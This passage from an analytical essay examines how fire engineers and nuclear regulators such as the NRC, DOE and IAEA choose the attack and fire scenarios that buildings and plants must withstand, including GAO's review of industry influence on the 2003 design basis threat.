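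In all three versions the engineer also checks whether the attack damages walls and other passive protection. The third version is tougher than the Australian robustness check, which disables one system at a time. If the sprinkler pump has a flat battery and the bomb destroys the alarm panel, the building's fire protection has to work without either. If it can't, the engineer judges whether the pump failure is unlikely enough to accept. If the three versions are inconclusive, Nilsson recommends a full risk assessment with probabilities.

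If a building fails even with all its active systems working, Nilsson's method lets the engineer improve the protection, lower the objective or conclude that the scenario was too severe. A building could then pass because someone weakened the scenario after seeing the result, a flaw that matters for any required scenario. Robbins and colleagues are stricter at the selection stage and don't let an engineer drop a fire merely because it would be expensive to withstand.

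Nilsson lets the owners, tenants and authorities involved decide which attacks the building should resist. He concedes that a reasonable severity is very hard to determine, and that nobody can tell how cautious a "worst credible" scenario is. He and his co-authors had not fully tested the method in practice when they published it, so it's better evidence of what engineers could do about attacks than of what they usually do.

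### Attacks as extreme events

Bukowski would classify the most severe attacks as extreme events, along with tornadoes. A regulator who moves an attack into that category removes the requirement to pass it, but the attack is as dangerous as before.

Engineers can use incident statistics to help choose the design-level fires, but many extreme attacks have never happened. Bukowski therefore says the scenarios should represent credible threats suggested by the intelligence community. These include ordinary bombs and often chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

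The attacks of September 11, 2001 show how far an extreme event can exceed a design-level one. The aircraft brought fuel into the World Trade Center towers and tore holes that let in air, so the fires burned about ten times as fast as they could have with normal ventilation. The crashes also cut the sprinkler pipes and destroyed two of the three stairways in one tower and all three in the other. A test that raised only the fire's growth rate, or disabled only one protection system, would have missed most of these effects.

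For explosives, Bukowski describes a rule that engineers can use despite the lack of statistics. The engineer assumes the largest bomb someone could get past the building's security plan. That may be a car full of explosives if cars can drive into an underground car park, or only what one person can carry if the owner closes it.

The rule is sensible because it gives the owner credit for security that limits the attacker. But it also makes both layers of protection depend on the same judgement about how well the security works. If the guards are worse than the plan assumes, a large bomb can get into a building that was tested only against a small one. An AI developer would run the same risk by testing a model's filters only against the attackers it expects to get past the identity checks.

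### Should severe attacks be left to security?

The main argument for leaving severe attacks to guards, barriers and police is cost. Nilsson cites an estimate that a US commercial building has between a one in ten million and a one in a million chance of a terrorist attack each year. Even at the higher figure, the chance over 50 years is only about one in 20,000. If every building had to withstand a bomb, nearly all the money would go to buildings that nobody ever attacks. Security staff can concentrate on the most likely targets and respond to new threats much faster than anyone can alter a building. Good security may also deter attackers. Nilsson, drawing on US government guidance, calls security the main protection against attacks.

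But he uses the same estimate to argue that engineers shouldn't ignore attacks, because it is in the same range as published limits on acceptable risk. He also thinks that the public wants more protection against catastrophes than a cost-benefit calculation would justify, and that such calculations leave out some of the harm. For example, people were still using public transport 19% less eight months after the 2005 London bombings.

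Security also works less well against arson than against bombs. Petrol is easy to get, and CFPA Europe notes that an arsonist may be a visitor, contractor or member of staff, who may have a good reason to be inside. It considers locks and lighting important but says that a person determined to start a fire is difficult to stop.

Protection against arson need not cost much extra either, since some of it also helps in accidents. *Design Fires for Deliberately Lit Fire Scenarios* (Richards, Fleischmann and Spearpoint, 2008) describes concern in New Zealand about residential towers with only one means of escape, where a fire lit in the stairwell could endanger everyone. A regulator can address this by requiring a second staircase, and doesn't need to identify likely arsonists to do so.

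It is probably better to treat arson separately from attacks with large bombs or aircraft. Regulators have good reason to make a deliberately lit fire a required scenario where arson is common, as in schools, or where one fire could trap everybody. Nilsson and colleagues likewise conclude that designers need to account for arson when its probability is high. Large bombs and aircraft are better suited to security measures and beyond-design study, except at unusually attractive targets. Fire Risk Heritage's *Attacks on Worship Sites* (2025) argues for scenarios specific to places of worship.

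How a fire code treats attacks affects who bears the remaining risk. If the code leaves attacks out, the people inside the building bear the physical danger, and insurers may bear much of the financial loss. The owner can truthfully say that the building complied. The police and the building's managers are responsible for preventing attacks, and an ordinary visitor can't check whether either is doing enough.

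If the code covers attacks, building owners pay for the protection and probably pass some of the cost on in rents. The regulator then has to defend the severity it chose, and the people in the building still bear the risk of a more severe attack. Richards and colleagues write that when to include deliberate fires is "primarily a political decision for the regulator". That seems right, because an engineer can estimate these risks but has no special authority to decide who should bear them.

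Deciding building by building, as Nilsson proposes, can leave tenants with risks they never agreed to. A shop that nobody wants to attack may share a building with an office that is a target. In the transport hub Nilsson studied, the tenants he interviewed didn't know what fire plans their neighbours had.

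## How do security regulators decide which attackers a site must withstand?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses commercial reactors in the United States, decides which attackers the owners of nuclear power plants must prepare for. It describes these attackers in its design basis threat, and every plant must have guards, barriers and plans to defend against them.

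Part of the description is secret, but *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) gives a detailed public account of how the NRC wrote it. In that report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the April 2003 version. The NRC had strengthened that version after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### What plants must assume

The public part of the design basis threat is a regulation. The government's online text as of July 2026, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, lists what a plant must assume about people who want to release radiation by sabotage:

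- They can attack as one group, several groups or separate individuals, through one entry point or many.
- They have military skills, are willing to kill or die, and know which equipment to destroy.
- They have help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the fighting.
- They have hand-held automatic weapons with silencers, and carry explosives and incapacitating agents.
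- They can bring people and equipment close to the plant by land or water.
- They may use a vehicle bomb on land or water, and may time it to go with an assault.
- They may launch a cyber attack.

A nearly identical list covers thieves who want material for a nuclear weapon.

The regulation leaves out the number of attackers, the size of the bomb, the exact weapons and the weight each person can carry. The NRC keeps those details in restricted documents. Outsiders can find out who the assumed attackers are and what they want, but not most of what they can do.

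According to GAO, to pass, guards must stop the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. They don't have to defeat the attackers, GAO says, because that might require offensive tactics that the law forbids private guards to use. In mock attacks, the attacking team tries to reach a "target set", the smallest collection of equipment whose loss would release radiation.

### Two limits on the threat

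The design basis threat is weaker than the strongest attack somebody could mount. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced much of the current wording, argues that nobody could cover every conceivable attack, because people can always conceive of another. The agency's staff instead consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for.

The NRC also considers what a site's guards can handle. *Nuclear Power Plants* (Holt and Andrews, 2006), a briefing for Congress, quotes the NRC's description of its 2003 design basis threat as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. Guards can generally get only the weapons available to civilians. A 2005 law lets the NRC authorise more powerful ones, but the most powerful are still reserved for the military and the police.

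So there are two limits. Let *A* be the strongest attacker that the intelligence supports and *G* the strongest that private guards can reasonably be expected to stop. The required threat level is then the lower of the two:

*D* = min(*A*, *G*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligence indicates a plant could face up to 12 attackers, and private guards can reasonably be expected to stop eight. The plant must prepare for eight, and someone else has to deal with the possibility of nine to 12. If intelligence indicated at most eight, the plant would face the same requirement, but there would be no larger attack for someone else to handle. A plant that passes is in a much better position in the second case, but a reader who knows only the required number can't tell which case applies.

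### How the staff screen a capability

The NRC gathers no intelligence of its own. Its threat assessment staff read reports from intelligence and law enforcement agencies and decide whether a given weapon, tool or tactic belongs in the design basis threat. In 1999 they began to develop a fixed procedure for this, and GAO describes how it works:

1. **Initial exclusions.** The staff set aside anything already in the design basis threat and anything that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group.
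2. **Who has shown the capability?** They ask whether the group operates across borders or in the United States, or only in other countries.
3. **Where?** A capability shown in North America or another stable region counts for more than one shown in a civil war. The NRC reasons that terrorists in the United States would find it harder to keep their plans secret and move their equipment.
4. **How often, and how easily can others get it?** The staff check how frequently attackers have used it and whether it is for sale on the open or black market.
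5. **Against what?** They consider the attackers' motive and tactics, and whether the target had security like a nuclear plant's. In October 2002, for example, Chechen rebels attacked a Moscow theatre, which had far less.
6. **Recommendation.** The staff may consult other agencies before deciding what to recommend. Their office reviews the recommendation, and the NRC's commissioners settle the matter by majority vote.

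The evidence is often mixed. In 2003 the staff recommended including one weapon that nobody had used in an attack in the United States, because it had turned up in weapons caches there. They recommended another because it was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. But they advised against including attackers who enter a plant by air, because they had found few cases of that tactic being used against fixed sites.

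### The number of attackers

The NRC won't disclose how many attackers a site must withstand, but it has described how it chose the number. Analysts looked at group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and checked for long-term trends. They also studied terrorists' manuals on armed assault and the small number of attacks on protected sites.

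According to the staff, the result falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells. This is less precise than the 95% fractile that fire engineers use for fuel loads, because the share of cells that are larger is unspecified. The staff considered a higher number but decided that a larger cell would be more likely to be detected before it could attack.

Members of the public objected that 19 hijackers took part in the September 11 attacks. The NRC replied that official sources disagreed on how to count the attacks. The government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, whereas the FBI counted one act of terrorism by four teams. An analyst could therefore add either four groups of about five people or a single group of 19 to the data. The NRC staff concluded that several cells like these would not necessarily converge on one plant.

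### Bombs, equipment and insiders

To set the size of the vehicle bomb, the staff looked at bombs terrorists had already detonated. The largest in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT. The bomb that hit a US military residence in Saudi Arabia in 1996 was one of the largest anywhere. The staff considered several sizes and rejected a larger one from a draft because terrorists had rarely used bombs that big. The size they chose was still larger than most past vehicle bombs.

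One commissioner preferred to require plants to withstand the larger bomb. Some plants don't have enough land to put barriers far enough from the reactor for that, so the commissioner suggested exempting them and requiring them to withstand a smaller bomb. This seems a better way to handle a requirement that some sites can't meet, because it leaves the threat assessment unchanged and records the shortfall, at least where people with access to the restricted documents can see it.

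The staff decided that the waterborne bomb only had to be big enough to seriously damage the structure that draws in cooling water, because a larger one would add little. They also considered how much the boats found near plants could carry.

Attackers face a trade-off in how much equipment to carry, because more explosives slow them down. The staff set a maximum weight based on the experience of colleagues and contractors with security backgrounds. The commissioners lowered it, and three of them wanted more study of whether a heavier load would weaken the attack.

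The commissioners accepted that an insider might take an active part, but said a plant could make this less likely with a programme of background checks, drug testing, psychological evaluation and yearly reviews by supervisors. In 2007 the NRC also removed the word "individual" from the insider provision so that it could cover more than one person.

### Stronger attackers where the harm would be worse

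The US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for nuclear weapons sites, writes its own design basis threats. Under its graded approach, a site must withstand stronger attackers if a successful attack would do more harm. DOE officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a nuclear weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage that releases radiation, so sites that store weapons, or material for them, must withstand the most demanding threat.

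If attackers too strong for a site arrive *f* times a year and each successful attack does harm *C*, the expected harm is *f* × *C* a year. A second site where a successful attack would do 100 times as much harm has the same expected harm only if attackers too strong for it arrive a hundredth as often. It must therefore withstand stronger attackers than the first site. Nobody has reliable values of *f* for nuclear sites, so in practice regulators use judgement to decide how much stronger.

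NRC officials also justified the difference to GAO by saying that theft takes more capable people, since a thief has to get into a site and out again, while a saboteur who is willing to die only has to get in. The difference in harm is a better argument, because the difficulty of theft is a good reason to expect strong thieves but doesn't show that saboteurs will be weak.

The NRC also sets stricter requirements for some threats and sites than for others. Its design basis threats for theft and sabotage have almost the same public wording, but the restricted details are more demanding for theft of weapons material. Research reactors don't have to meet either design basis threat, even if they hold highly enriched uranium, because the NRC considers the risk from them relatively low.

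In another case, the NRC exempted the Catawba power plant from some of the protection requirements because it decided that thieves would not find the plant's test fuel attractive. The plant had received four test fuel assemblies containing enough plutonium for the theft threat to apply, but each was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and the plutonium was dilute and hard to extract.

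The graded approach explains less about the difference between the two agencies' threats for sabotage, where the potential harm is of a similar kind. GAO compared the NRC's 2003 threat with DOE's from October 2004. Both agencies had used similar intelligence about the size of terrorist cells and about vehicle bombs. Yet DOE's threat was generally more demanding and included weapons that the NRC had left out. Adding them would have forced power plants to take substantial extra measures. The likeliest explanation is that the NRC set a lower limit on what it could expect of the defenders, which is *G* in the formula above. (GAO's comparison doesn't show whether the gap still exists.)

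### Enemies of the United States

A separate rule exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The NRC's predecessor adopted it in 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack a nuclear plant in Florida.

The rule classifies attackers by who they are, which is awkward when a terrorist group has weapons that people associate with armies. The NRC did not use the rule to exempt plants from defending against al-Qaeda. But when the commissioners removed two weapons that the staff had recommended in 2003, one commissioner called them characteristic of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the threat had grown but asked whether private guards could reasonably face it. GAO found that the commissioners had never agreed on a definition of an enemy or criteria for what was reasonable.

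In 2007 the NRC tried to separate the design basis threat from the question of whether an attacker is an enemy of the state. It defined the threat by what attackers can do, regardless of their nationality or sponsor, and called any attack that exceeds it "beyond" the design basis threat. This definition is clearer, and it lets the NRC raise the threat level if private guards become more capable. The commissioners still decide what "reasonable" means, because they wanted to keep that discretion.

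### Who answers for an attack from the air

An air attack is the most prominent threat that the NRC does not require sites to defend against. Stopping a hostile aircraft would take military weapons. Someone would also have to identify the aircraft and get permission to fire within minutes, and the debris could land on people nearby. The NRC therefore assigns active defence to the military and aviation security agencies.

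Plants are still responsible for limiting the damage. Since 2002 they have had to plan how to keep the reactor and the spent fuel cool after an explosion or fire destroys a large area of the site. The NRC also commissioned engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found that a large aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

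About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule asked the NRC to consider surrounding reactors with shields of steel beams and cables, or something similar. The agency rejected the idea as unnecessary given the measures already in place. A related rule requires applicants to assess what an aircraft impact would do to their reactor design. The NRC has since proposed letting that rule expire on January 8, 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

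Some commenters wanted the owners' duties clearly separated from the government's. The NRC answered that this was neither possible nor desirable, because it wanted everybody to respond with whatever they had. That makes sense during an attack, when overlapping duties do little harm. It is less convincing beforehand, when somebody has to pay for equipment and each side may expect the other to do it. The NRC also can't order the armed forces to guard a plant, so its approach depends partly on agencies it doesn't control.

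### The international guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to decide which attackers a site must withstand. Its current guide is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, from 2021. The guidance isn't binding, but many countries have built it into their regulations.

A government begins with a national threat assessment, which is a record of the credible adversaries, their motives, their intentions and their capabilities. It can then write two kinds of document:

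- A **design basis threat** goes to the operators of high-consequence sites. They work out attack scenarios with the regulator and design protection that can withstand them.
- A **representative threat statement** is less detailed and covers a whole category of sites or materials, usually with less at stake. The regulator uses it to write a fixed list of security measures, and doesn't need to share the threat information with operators.

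The IAEA also suggests the more careful method, a design basis threat, for some lower-consequence sites, such as those where the intelligence is too uncertain.

The guide sets out five tasks for writing a design basis threat:

1. Screen the national assessment for adversaries who could and might cause unacceptable harm.
2. Sort these adversaries into types and collect the characteristics of each type.
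3. Adjust the characteristics for policy reasons, such as caution, cost and public confidence.
4. Tailor them to particular sites or activities.
5. Consult the other parties and settle the text.

The NRC screens capabilities one by one, whereas the IAEA starts with whole adversaries. The IAEA's method makes it easier to avoid defining an impossible attacker, such as one who carries the heaviest equipment and also moves fastest. Its guide warns against combining the most extreme characteristics of different adversaries unless they could realistically occur together.

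The IAEA is stricter about existing defences. It says a government should not dismiss an adversary because current security could stop them, since an operator might later remove a measure that the design basis threat no longer called for. The NRC comes close to this mistake when it counts staff screening as a reason to expect fewer active insiders. But it makes this allowance only if a plant runs the screening programme, which reduces the risk that the plant will drop it.

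The IAEA also wants governments to document why they excluded an adversary, and to reconsider if new information undermines the reason. The NRC did poorly by that standard in 2003. The memo summarising the commissioners' decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons, although individual commissioners had explained their votes.

The IAEA allows a government to lower the capabilities it assumes attackers have after weighing costs against benefits. The NRC, by contrast, says that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, although it may do so when writing the restricted guidance on how to comply. Critics suspected that the word "reasonable" allowed the NRC to consider cost anyway. A government that follows the IAEA's approach can at least state openly how much cost lowered the assumed threat.

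The NRC also skips most of the fourth task. It applies the same threat to all comparable plants and uses each plant's security plan to deal with local differences. This stops an owner from arguing for a weaker attacker, but the shared threat can leave out a danger specific to one location.

American practice may soon rely more heavily on the design basis threat. In June 2026, the NRC's *modernizing security requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones, which would save the industry an estimated $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that owners could dramatically weaken their protection. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported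 that the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the same executive order as the security proposal in October, but that rule was a different one. If the security proposal takes effect, plants will have fewer fixed measures to fall back on when the design basis threat is too weak.

### Can past attacks predict the next one?

The method's main weakness is that it infers future attacks on nuclear plants from past attacks on other targets. Information about threats to the plants themselves is very limited. The intelligence and law enforcement officials whom GAO interviewed had no information that contradicted the NRC's conclusions, but they stressed how uncertain the size of a future attack was. DOE also had trouble finding past attacks that resembled a ground assault on a nuclear site.

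A calculation shows how little a short record can rule out. If none of *n* past attacks involved a certain tactic, the highest frequency that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is about 1% for 300 attacks and 26% for ten. A tactic that never appears in ten attacks on protected sites could therefore feature in about a quarter of all such attacks. The larger sample gives a lower figure, but most of its attacks were on places with far less security.

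Even these figures assume that future attackers will resemble a random sample of past ones, but attackers may study the plant and bring whatever they need to defeat its defenses. A cell that bombs a market needs only a few people, so the size of such cells is weak evidence of how many people would try to fight past armed guards. The evidence on weapons is better, since a group can buy a weapon on the black market whatever it plans to attack. The NRC's estimate of the number of attackers therefore deserves less confidence than its list of weapons.

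The September 11 attacks are a hard test for this kind of reasoning. A month earlier, an analyst counting how often terrorists had flown airliners into buildings would have found almost no precedent. Holt and Andrews note that the designers of America's reactors had not contemplated such an attack either. Al-Qaeda had considered nuclear plants as targets while planning the attacks, but a count of past attacks on plants could not have shown this. The 19 hijackers also escaped detection long enough to act, although a group that large is supposed to run a high risk of discovery. This weakens the argument about detection, though one case doesn't refute it.

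In the NRC's defence, its staff look at more than completed attacks. They also study training manuals and videos, which can reveal a tactic before anyone uses it, and the statistical analysis included the rare large attacks. A regulator who ignored past attacks would have little basis for choosing any particular number, and could as easily demand too much as too little.

The IAEA goes further and tells governments to consider credible capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. Its guide mentions drones, missiles and directed energy weapons as possible means of attacking from a distance. The NRC's public regulation names none of these. The IAEA guide also allows a government to assume a more capable attacker to make up for uncertain intelligence. For a new site, it suggests considering a stronger attacker than the current assessment indicates, because adding protection later may cost more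 than building it in.

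## Are required scenarios chosen because they can be passed?

Critics of the NRC say that it bases the threat nuclear plants must defend against on what the plants can afford. Fire engineers are open to a similar suspicion because they often propose the fires that their own designs have to withstand. Critics now say much the same about AI companies. The best-documented case is the NRC's 2003 revision of its design basis threat. GAO's auditors compared the drafts with the industry's comments and the commissioners' votes, and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had voted.

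### What the industry asked for

In January 2003 the NRC's staff sent a draft of the new threat to plant owners, state governments, other federal agencies and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the nuclear industry. The staff asked the industry what private guards could reasonably defend against, what the defences would cost and how long plants would need. According to GAO, NEI objected to three parts of the draft.

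The first was the size of the vehicle bomb. NEI argued that terrorists were unlikely to use one so large, that the police would probably detect it, and that some plants didn't have enough land to keep it at a safe distance. NEI was willing to accept a smaller bomb.

NEI also wanted several weapons removed. It said that one would make the bullet-resistant shielding at plants obsolete, and that defending against another would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. It added that these weapons, like the large bomb, were typical of an enemy of the United States, which plants don't have to defend against.

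Finally, NEI objected to including an insider who joins in the violence. Plants had already tightened their checks on staff, and the industry knew of no cost-effective defence. It estimated $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for extra personnel.

For comparison, NEI estimated that the industry had spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements since September 2001, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. By NEI's figures, defending against the insider would have cost an average site about another $18 million within four years. NEI had a reason to estimate high, but the figures show why the industry cared.

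The staff sent their final proposal to the commissioners in April 2003.

| | What NEI wanted | Staff's April proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A smaller bomb | The size NEI had proposed | Accepted the staff's size |
| Weapons | Several taken out | Left out several, but kept at least one that NEI opposed | Took out two more |
| Violent insider | Taken out | Kept | Kept, with an allowance for staff screening |

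The staff gave these reasons for agreeing with NEI. Bombs as large as the one in the draft were rare, and the staff thought including one would not be reasonable or practical. Attackers had rarely used some of the weapons in armed assaults. Other weapons were common among violent criminals in the United States, but terrorists had seldom used them.

Most of this is about the threat, but "reasonable or practical" is about the defender. The staff also recommended including some of the same weapons in the separate threat that applies to sites holding material for nuclear weapons. They must have thought that attackers could plausibly have them, so rarity can't have been the whole reason for leaving them out at power plants. The graded approach may account for the rest.

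### The two weapons the commissioners removed

The commission had four members and one vacant seat at the time, and any change to the old threat needed three votes. Two reluctant commissioners could therefore stop a new weapon from being added.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) commissioners removed two weapons that the staff wanted to keep. The Government Accountability Office considered this significant because the staff had strong intelligence for including them. The Nuclear Energy Institute had objected to at least one of them, which the NRC's own analysts described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

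Some commissioners emphasised cost and others practicality, and one would have kept one of the weapons because he thought plants could afford the defence. In the same decision, the commissioners told the staff to study what defending against one of the weapons would require, including the cost. They had therefore left that weapon out before they knew whether plants could handle it. Waiting may have been sensible if they didn't want to order expensive equipment that might not work, but they had not established that private guards couldn't defend against the weapon.

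### Did the industry get its way?

GAO concluded that the NRC's process had created the appearance that the industry influenced the threat assessment, but did not conclude that the industry's wishes had caused the changes. NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of whether the required defences were reasonable. The head of the threat assessment staff said that the NRC had not made changes based *solely* on the industry's views, which does not rule out some influence.

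The same staff had collected the industry's comments while they analysed the intelligence. The NRC (2006) told GAO in a letter that it had done this deliberately, to strengthen security faster after the September 11 attacks. Normally it would write a proposal before asking for comments.

According to GAO, the intelligence had not changed when the staff made the changes NEI wanted, which is the most awkward fact for the NRC. But analysts can legitimately change their minds about the same evidence, and the smaller bomb was easy to defend because it was still larger than most past vehicle bombs.

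The staff chose exactly the size NEI had proposed, which is suspicious but not conclusive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 25% chance that NEI's comments determined the size. If the staff would have chosen the same size half the time anyway, because both sides were looking at the same past bombings, the match raises that chance to 40%. If they would have chosen it only a fifth of the time, the match raises it to about 63%. An outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because the NRC keeps the sizes secret.

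The insider is evidence on the other side, because the staff kept it even though NEI estimated that it would be very expensive. The commissioners then softened it but didn't remove it. They also kept the number of attackers the staff had recommended, although GAO doesn't list that number among NEI's main objections.

Danielle Brian, executive director of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that the NRC had "caved in" and that the threat reflected what the industry was willing to pay for. She said the commissioners had voted 3–1 to overrule their staff on the weapons. POGO believed these included heavy rifles with armour-piercing ammunition and rocket-propelled grenades, which Pentagon officials had found on sale in West Africa for less than $10 each. She added that a fairly cheap screen could protect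 against the grenades by setting them off before they hit the wall.

Brian's best argument was that DOE sites also relied on private guards, yet DOE required them to face weapons that the NRC had rejected, and three times as many attackers. She attributed the difference to DOE having no industry lobbying it. If DOE's private guards could face those weapons, the NRC couldn't simply say that private guards were incapable of it. The comparison is imperfect, because DOE's guards may have had different equipment and legal powers, and its strictest requirements applied to sites where an attack could do more harm. Brian was also wrong to blame the commissioners for shrinking the bomb, since the staff had already done so.

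In *GAO Report*, POGO described a later case involving two commercial sites that made fuel for the Navy and could together hold 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. GAO had reported in 2007 that the NRC required less of such sites than DOE did. According to Brian, the two sites had the same material as DOE's weapons sites but prepared for about half as many attackers, carrying less lethal weapons. The potential harm was similar, so it can't explain the difference. The NRC must have judged the attackers differently or expected less of the defenders, and industry pressure could have caused either.

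It is wrong to accuse the NRC of picking a threat that every plant could already withstand. Plants had to add guards, barriers and detection equipment, and some still struggled. At one plant GAO visited, mock attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises, and the owner spent another $37 million on security within six months. At another plant, mock attackers destroyed three of their four targets. A more plausible accusation is that the NRC raised the threat only as far as the industry would accept.

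### What GAO recommended and what the NRC adopted

GAO made two recommendations about how the NRC should write the threat:

1. Someone other than the threat assessment staff should collect comments from the industry.
2. The commissioners should write down which factors make a threat unreasonable for private guards to face, and how they weigh those factors.

The NRC said it had already gone back to writing a proposal before asking for comments. GAO didn't think this was enough. Threat assessment is continuous, so analysts who meet with the industry after one proposal are also meeting with it before the next.

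The NRC later went further. According to GAO, the threat assessment branch now gives senior managers an initial assessment before it collects outside comments on a proposed change, and another branch evaluates the comments first. Both branches belong to the same office, so the separation is modest, but anyone with access to the initial assessment can compare it with the final threat.

The NRC resisted the second recommendation. It denied that its decisions were arbitrary and considered the record of the commissioners' votes a sufficient explanation. It also argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict their judgement. This is a reasonable concern, since a rule that excluded any defence costing more than a fixed sum, for example, could force the commissioners to ignore a new and serious threat. GAO replied that it wanted only general criteria. It had also read the voting record and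 found that commissioners used different standards.

The record couldn't reassure the public anyway, because the details are restricted. Published criteria would let people outside the NRC know whether cost counted, even if they couldn't know which weapons the commissioners had discussed.

GAO eventually marked this recommendation as implemented too, citing the 2007 rule on the design basis threat. It noted that the rule clarified the exemption for enemies of the United States, which was directed at attacks that typically only foreign military organisations could carry out. That answers part of the question, but GAO mentions no list of factors for deciding what is reasonable and no weights, so "implemented" seems to overstate what was done.

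### When designers choose their own fires

In nuclear security, the NRC at least decides which threats the industry must defend against. In fire engineering, the person proposing the scenarios often works for the client who wants the design approved.

The Society of Fire Protection Engineers' guide deals with this partly by telling engineers to settle the pass criteria and the fires before they develop trial designs. Even then, an engineer may already have a good idea of what the architect wants to build.

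New Zealand used this system for about twenty years. BRANZ's *Fire safety in multi-storey apartments* reports that the country adopted performance-based fire design enthusiastically when its Building Code came into force in 1992. USTC's *The New Zealand Experience with a Performance-Based Building Code* (2015) summarises a 2012 talk on the results by Charles Fleischmann, a fire engineering professor who helped to write the replacement. The fire engineer recommended the scenarios, the design fires, the pass criteria and the method of assessment, and changed any design that failed until it passed. Fleischmann said that engineers' choices varied significantly, which led to inconsistent designs and, in some buildings, inconsistent safety.

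An engineer with that much freedom can also change the fire that the design is tested against. The two-door hall described earlier passed with the fast fire but failed with the ultrafast one. Its engineer could add two doors, or argue that nothing in the storeroom would burn that quickly. That argument might well be correct, but an engineer has a much stronger reason to look for it after seeing the hall fail.

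Fire engineers have long worried about how to choose scenarios. *Using Fire Scenarios Properly* (Hall and Sapochetti, 1999) covers the difference between typical fires and especially challenging ones, whether one design fire can represent all the others in its class, and which scenarios a building can and can't handle. A fire that no practical building can withstand makes a poor requirement, but a designer may also say a building can't handle a fire when designing for it is merely inconvenient.

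### Why New Zealand fixed its scenarios

New Zealand's new method, C/VM2, took effect in April 2012, according to the Department of Building and Housing's *C/VM2 Verification Method*. It sets ten scenarios, the design fires and the pass criteria, so the engineer no longer recommends them. Some scenarios require no calculation. For a smouldering fire near a bedroom, for example, the method requires a detection and alarm system that meets a recognised standard.

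Inconsistency was probably not the only reason for the change. *The Next Generation of Performance-Based Fire Safety Engineering in New Zealand* traces it to a new Building Act in 2004, which prompted a review of whether the code's requirements were measurable enough. The review borrowed an idea from structural engineering, where the rules, not the designer, set the loads that a structure must carry. The same paper predicted that the new rules, C/VM2, would substantially reduce inconsistency and inefficiency.

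None of this shows that New Zealand's engineers chose easy fires on purpose. Choices also vary when honest engineers disagree, and some may have chosen fires that were too severe, which would help explain the inefficiency.

C/VM2 also had to set the difficulty of its fixed scenarios. *Applying the New Zealand Performance Based Design Fire Framework to Buildings Designed* (Yip, 2011), which covers buildings designed under an American code, explains that the scenarios were meant to challenge a building but give roughly the same safety as New Zealand's ordinary rules. In a sense, then, C/VM2 did choose scenarios that could be passed, since an ordinary building was supposed to be about good enough. But the choice was made openly and applied to everyone, which is much easier to defend than an engineer choosing scenarios for one client. The scenarios are still only as good as the ordinary rules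 they were matched to.

Australia's experience shows how uncertain that benchmark can be. In a review of fire engineering methods for the Warren Centre at the University of Sydney, Lange, Torero and colleagues (2019) report a trial of Australia's proposed scenarios on several simple buildings that followed the ordinary rules. The buildings failed both the scenarios and the Australian Building Codes Board's own criteria for tolerable risk.

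A regulator can respond to such a result by tightening the ordinary rules, easing the scenarios, or, as in the method Australia adopted, comparing each new design with a reference building instead of a fixed limit. The order of events looks suspicious, as it does with the NRC's bomb, but it doesn't show what the Board's reasons were.

Lange and colleagues raise a deeper objection to fixed scenarios. They argue that because a fire depends on the building, including its sprinklers, the designer has to choose the fires, and testing a design against fires specified in advance is a contradiction. They also worry that designers will check the listed scenarios and ignore new dangers, so that the bare minimum becomes the accepted standard.

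The second worry is serious, but the first seems overstated. A regulator can fix where a fire starts, how fast it grows at first and which protection system has failed, and leave what the sprinklers do next to the calculation. The designer can then influence the fire only by changing the building, not the assumptions.

A fixed list also still leaves the designer some choices. Under C/VM2, the engineer has to agree with the other parties where in the building to place the most challenging fire. As of 2022, the method also didn't cover hospitals, stadiums or buildings over 60 metres tall. Designers of those buildings could propose their own analysis, but they had to convince the approving authority. Designers therefore had the most freedom on some of the buildings where a bad choice could hurt the most people.

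### Three ways to end up with an easier test

The accusation that a regulator chose a scenario because it could be passed can mean three different things: the regulator lowered its estimate of the threat, decided that part of the threat was someone else's responsibility, or fitted the test to a result it already knew.

Take the invented plant from the previous section, where intelligence indicated up to 12 attackers but the regulator expected private guards to stop only eight. Now suppose that the plant can stop only six, and the regulator changes the requirement to six. It could have done so in any of these ways:

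- **Lowering the estimate.** The analysts look at the intelligence again and conclude that at most six attackers would come.
- **Leaving part of the threat to others.** The analysts still say 12, but the regulator decides that guards should have to stop only six and that the police or the army must deal with larger groups.
- **Fitting the test to the result.** Nobody changes either judgement. The regulator writes "six" because the plant can stop six.

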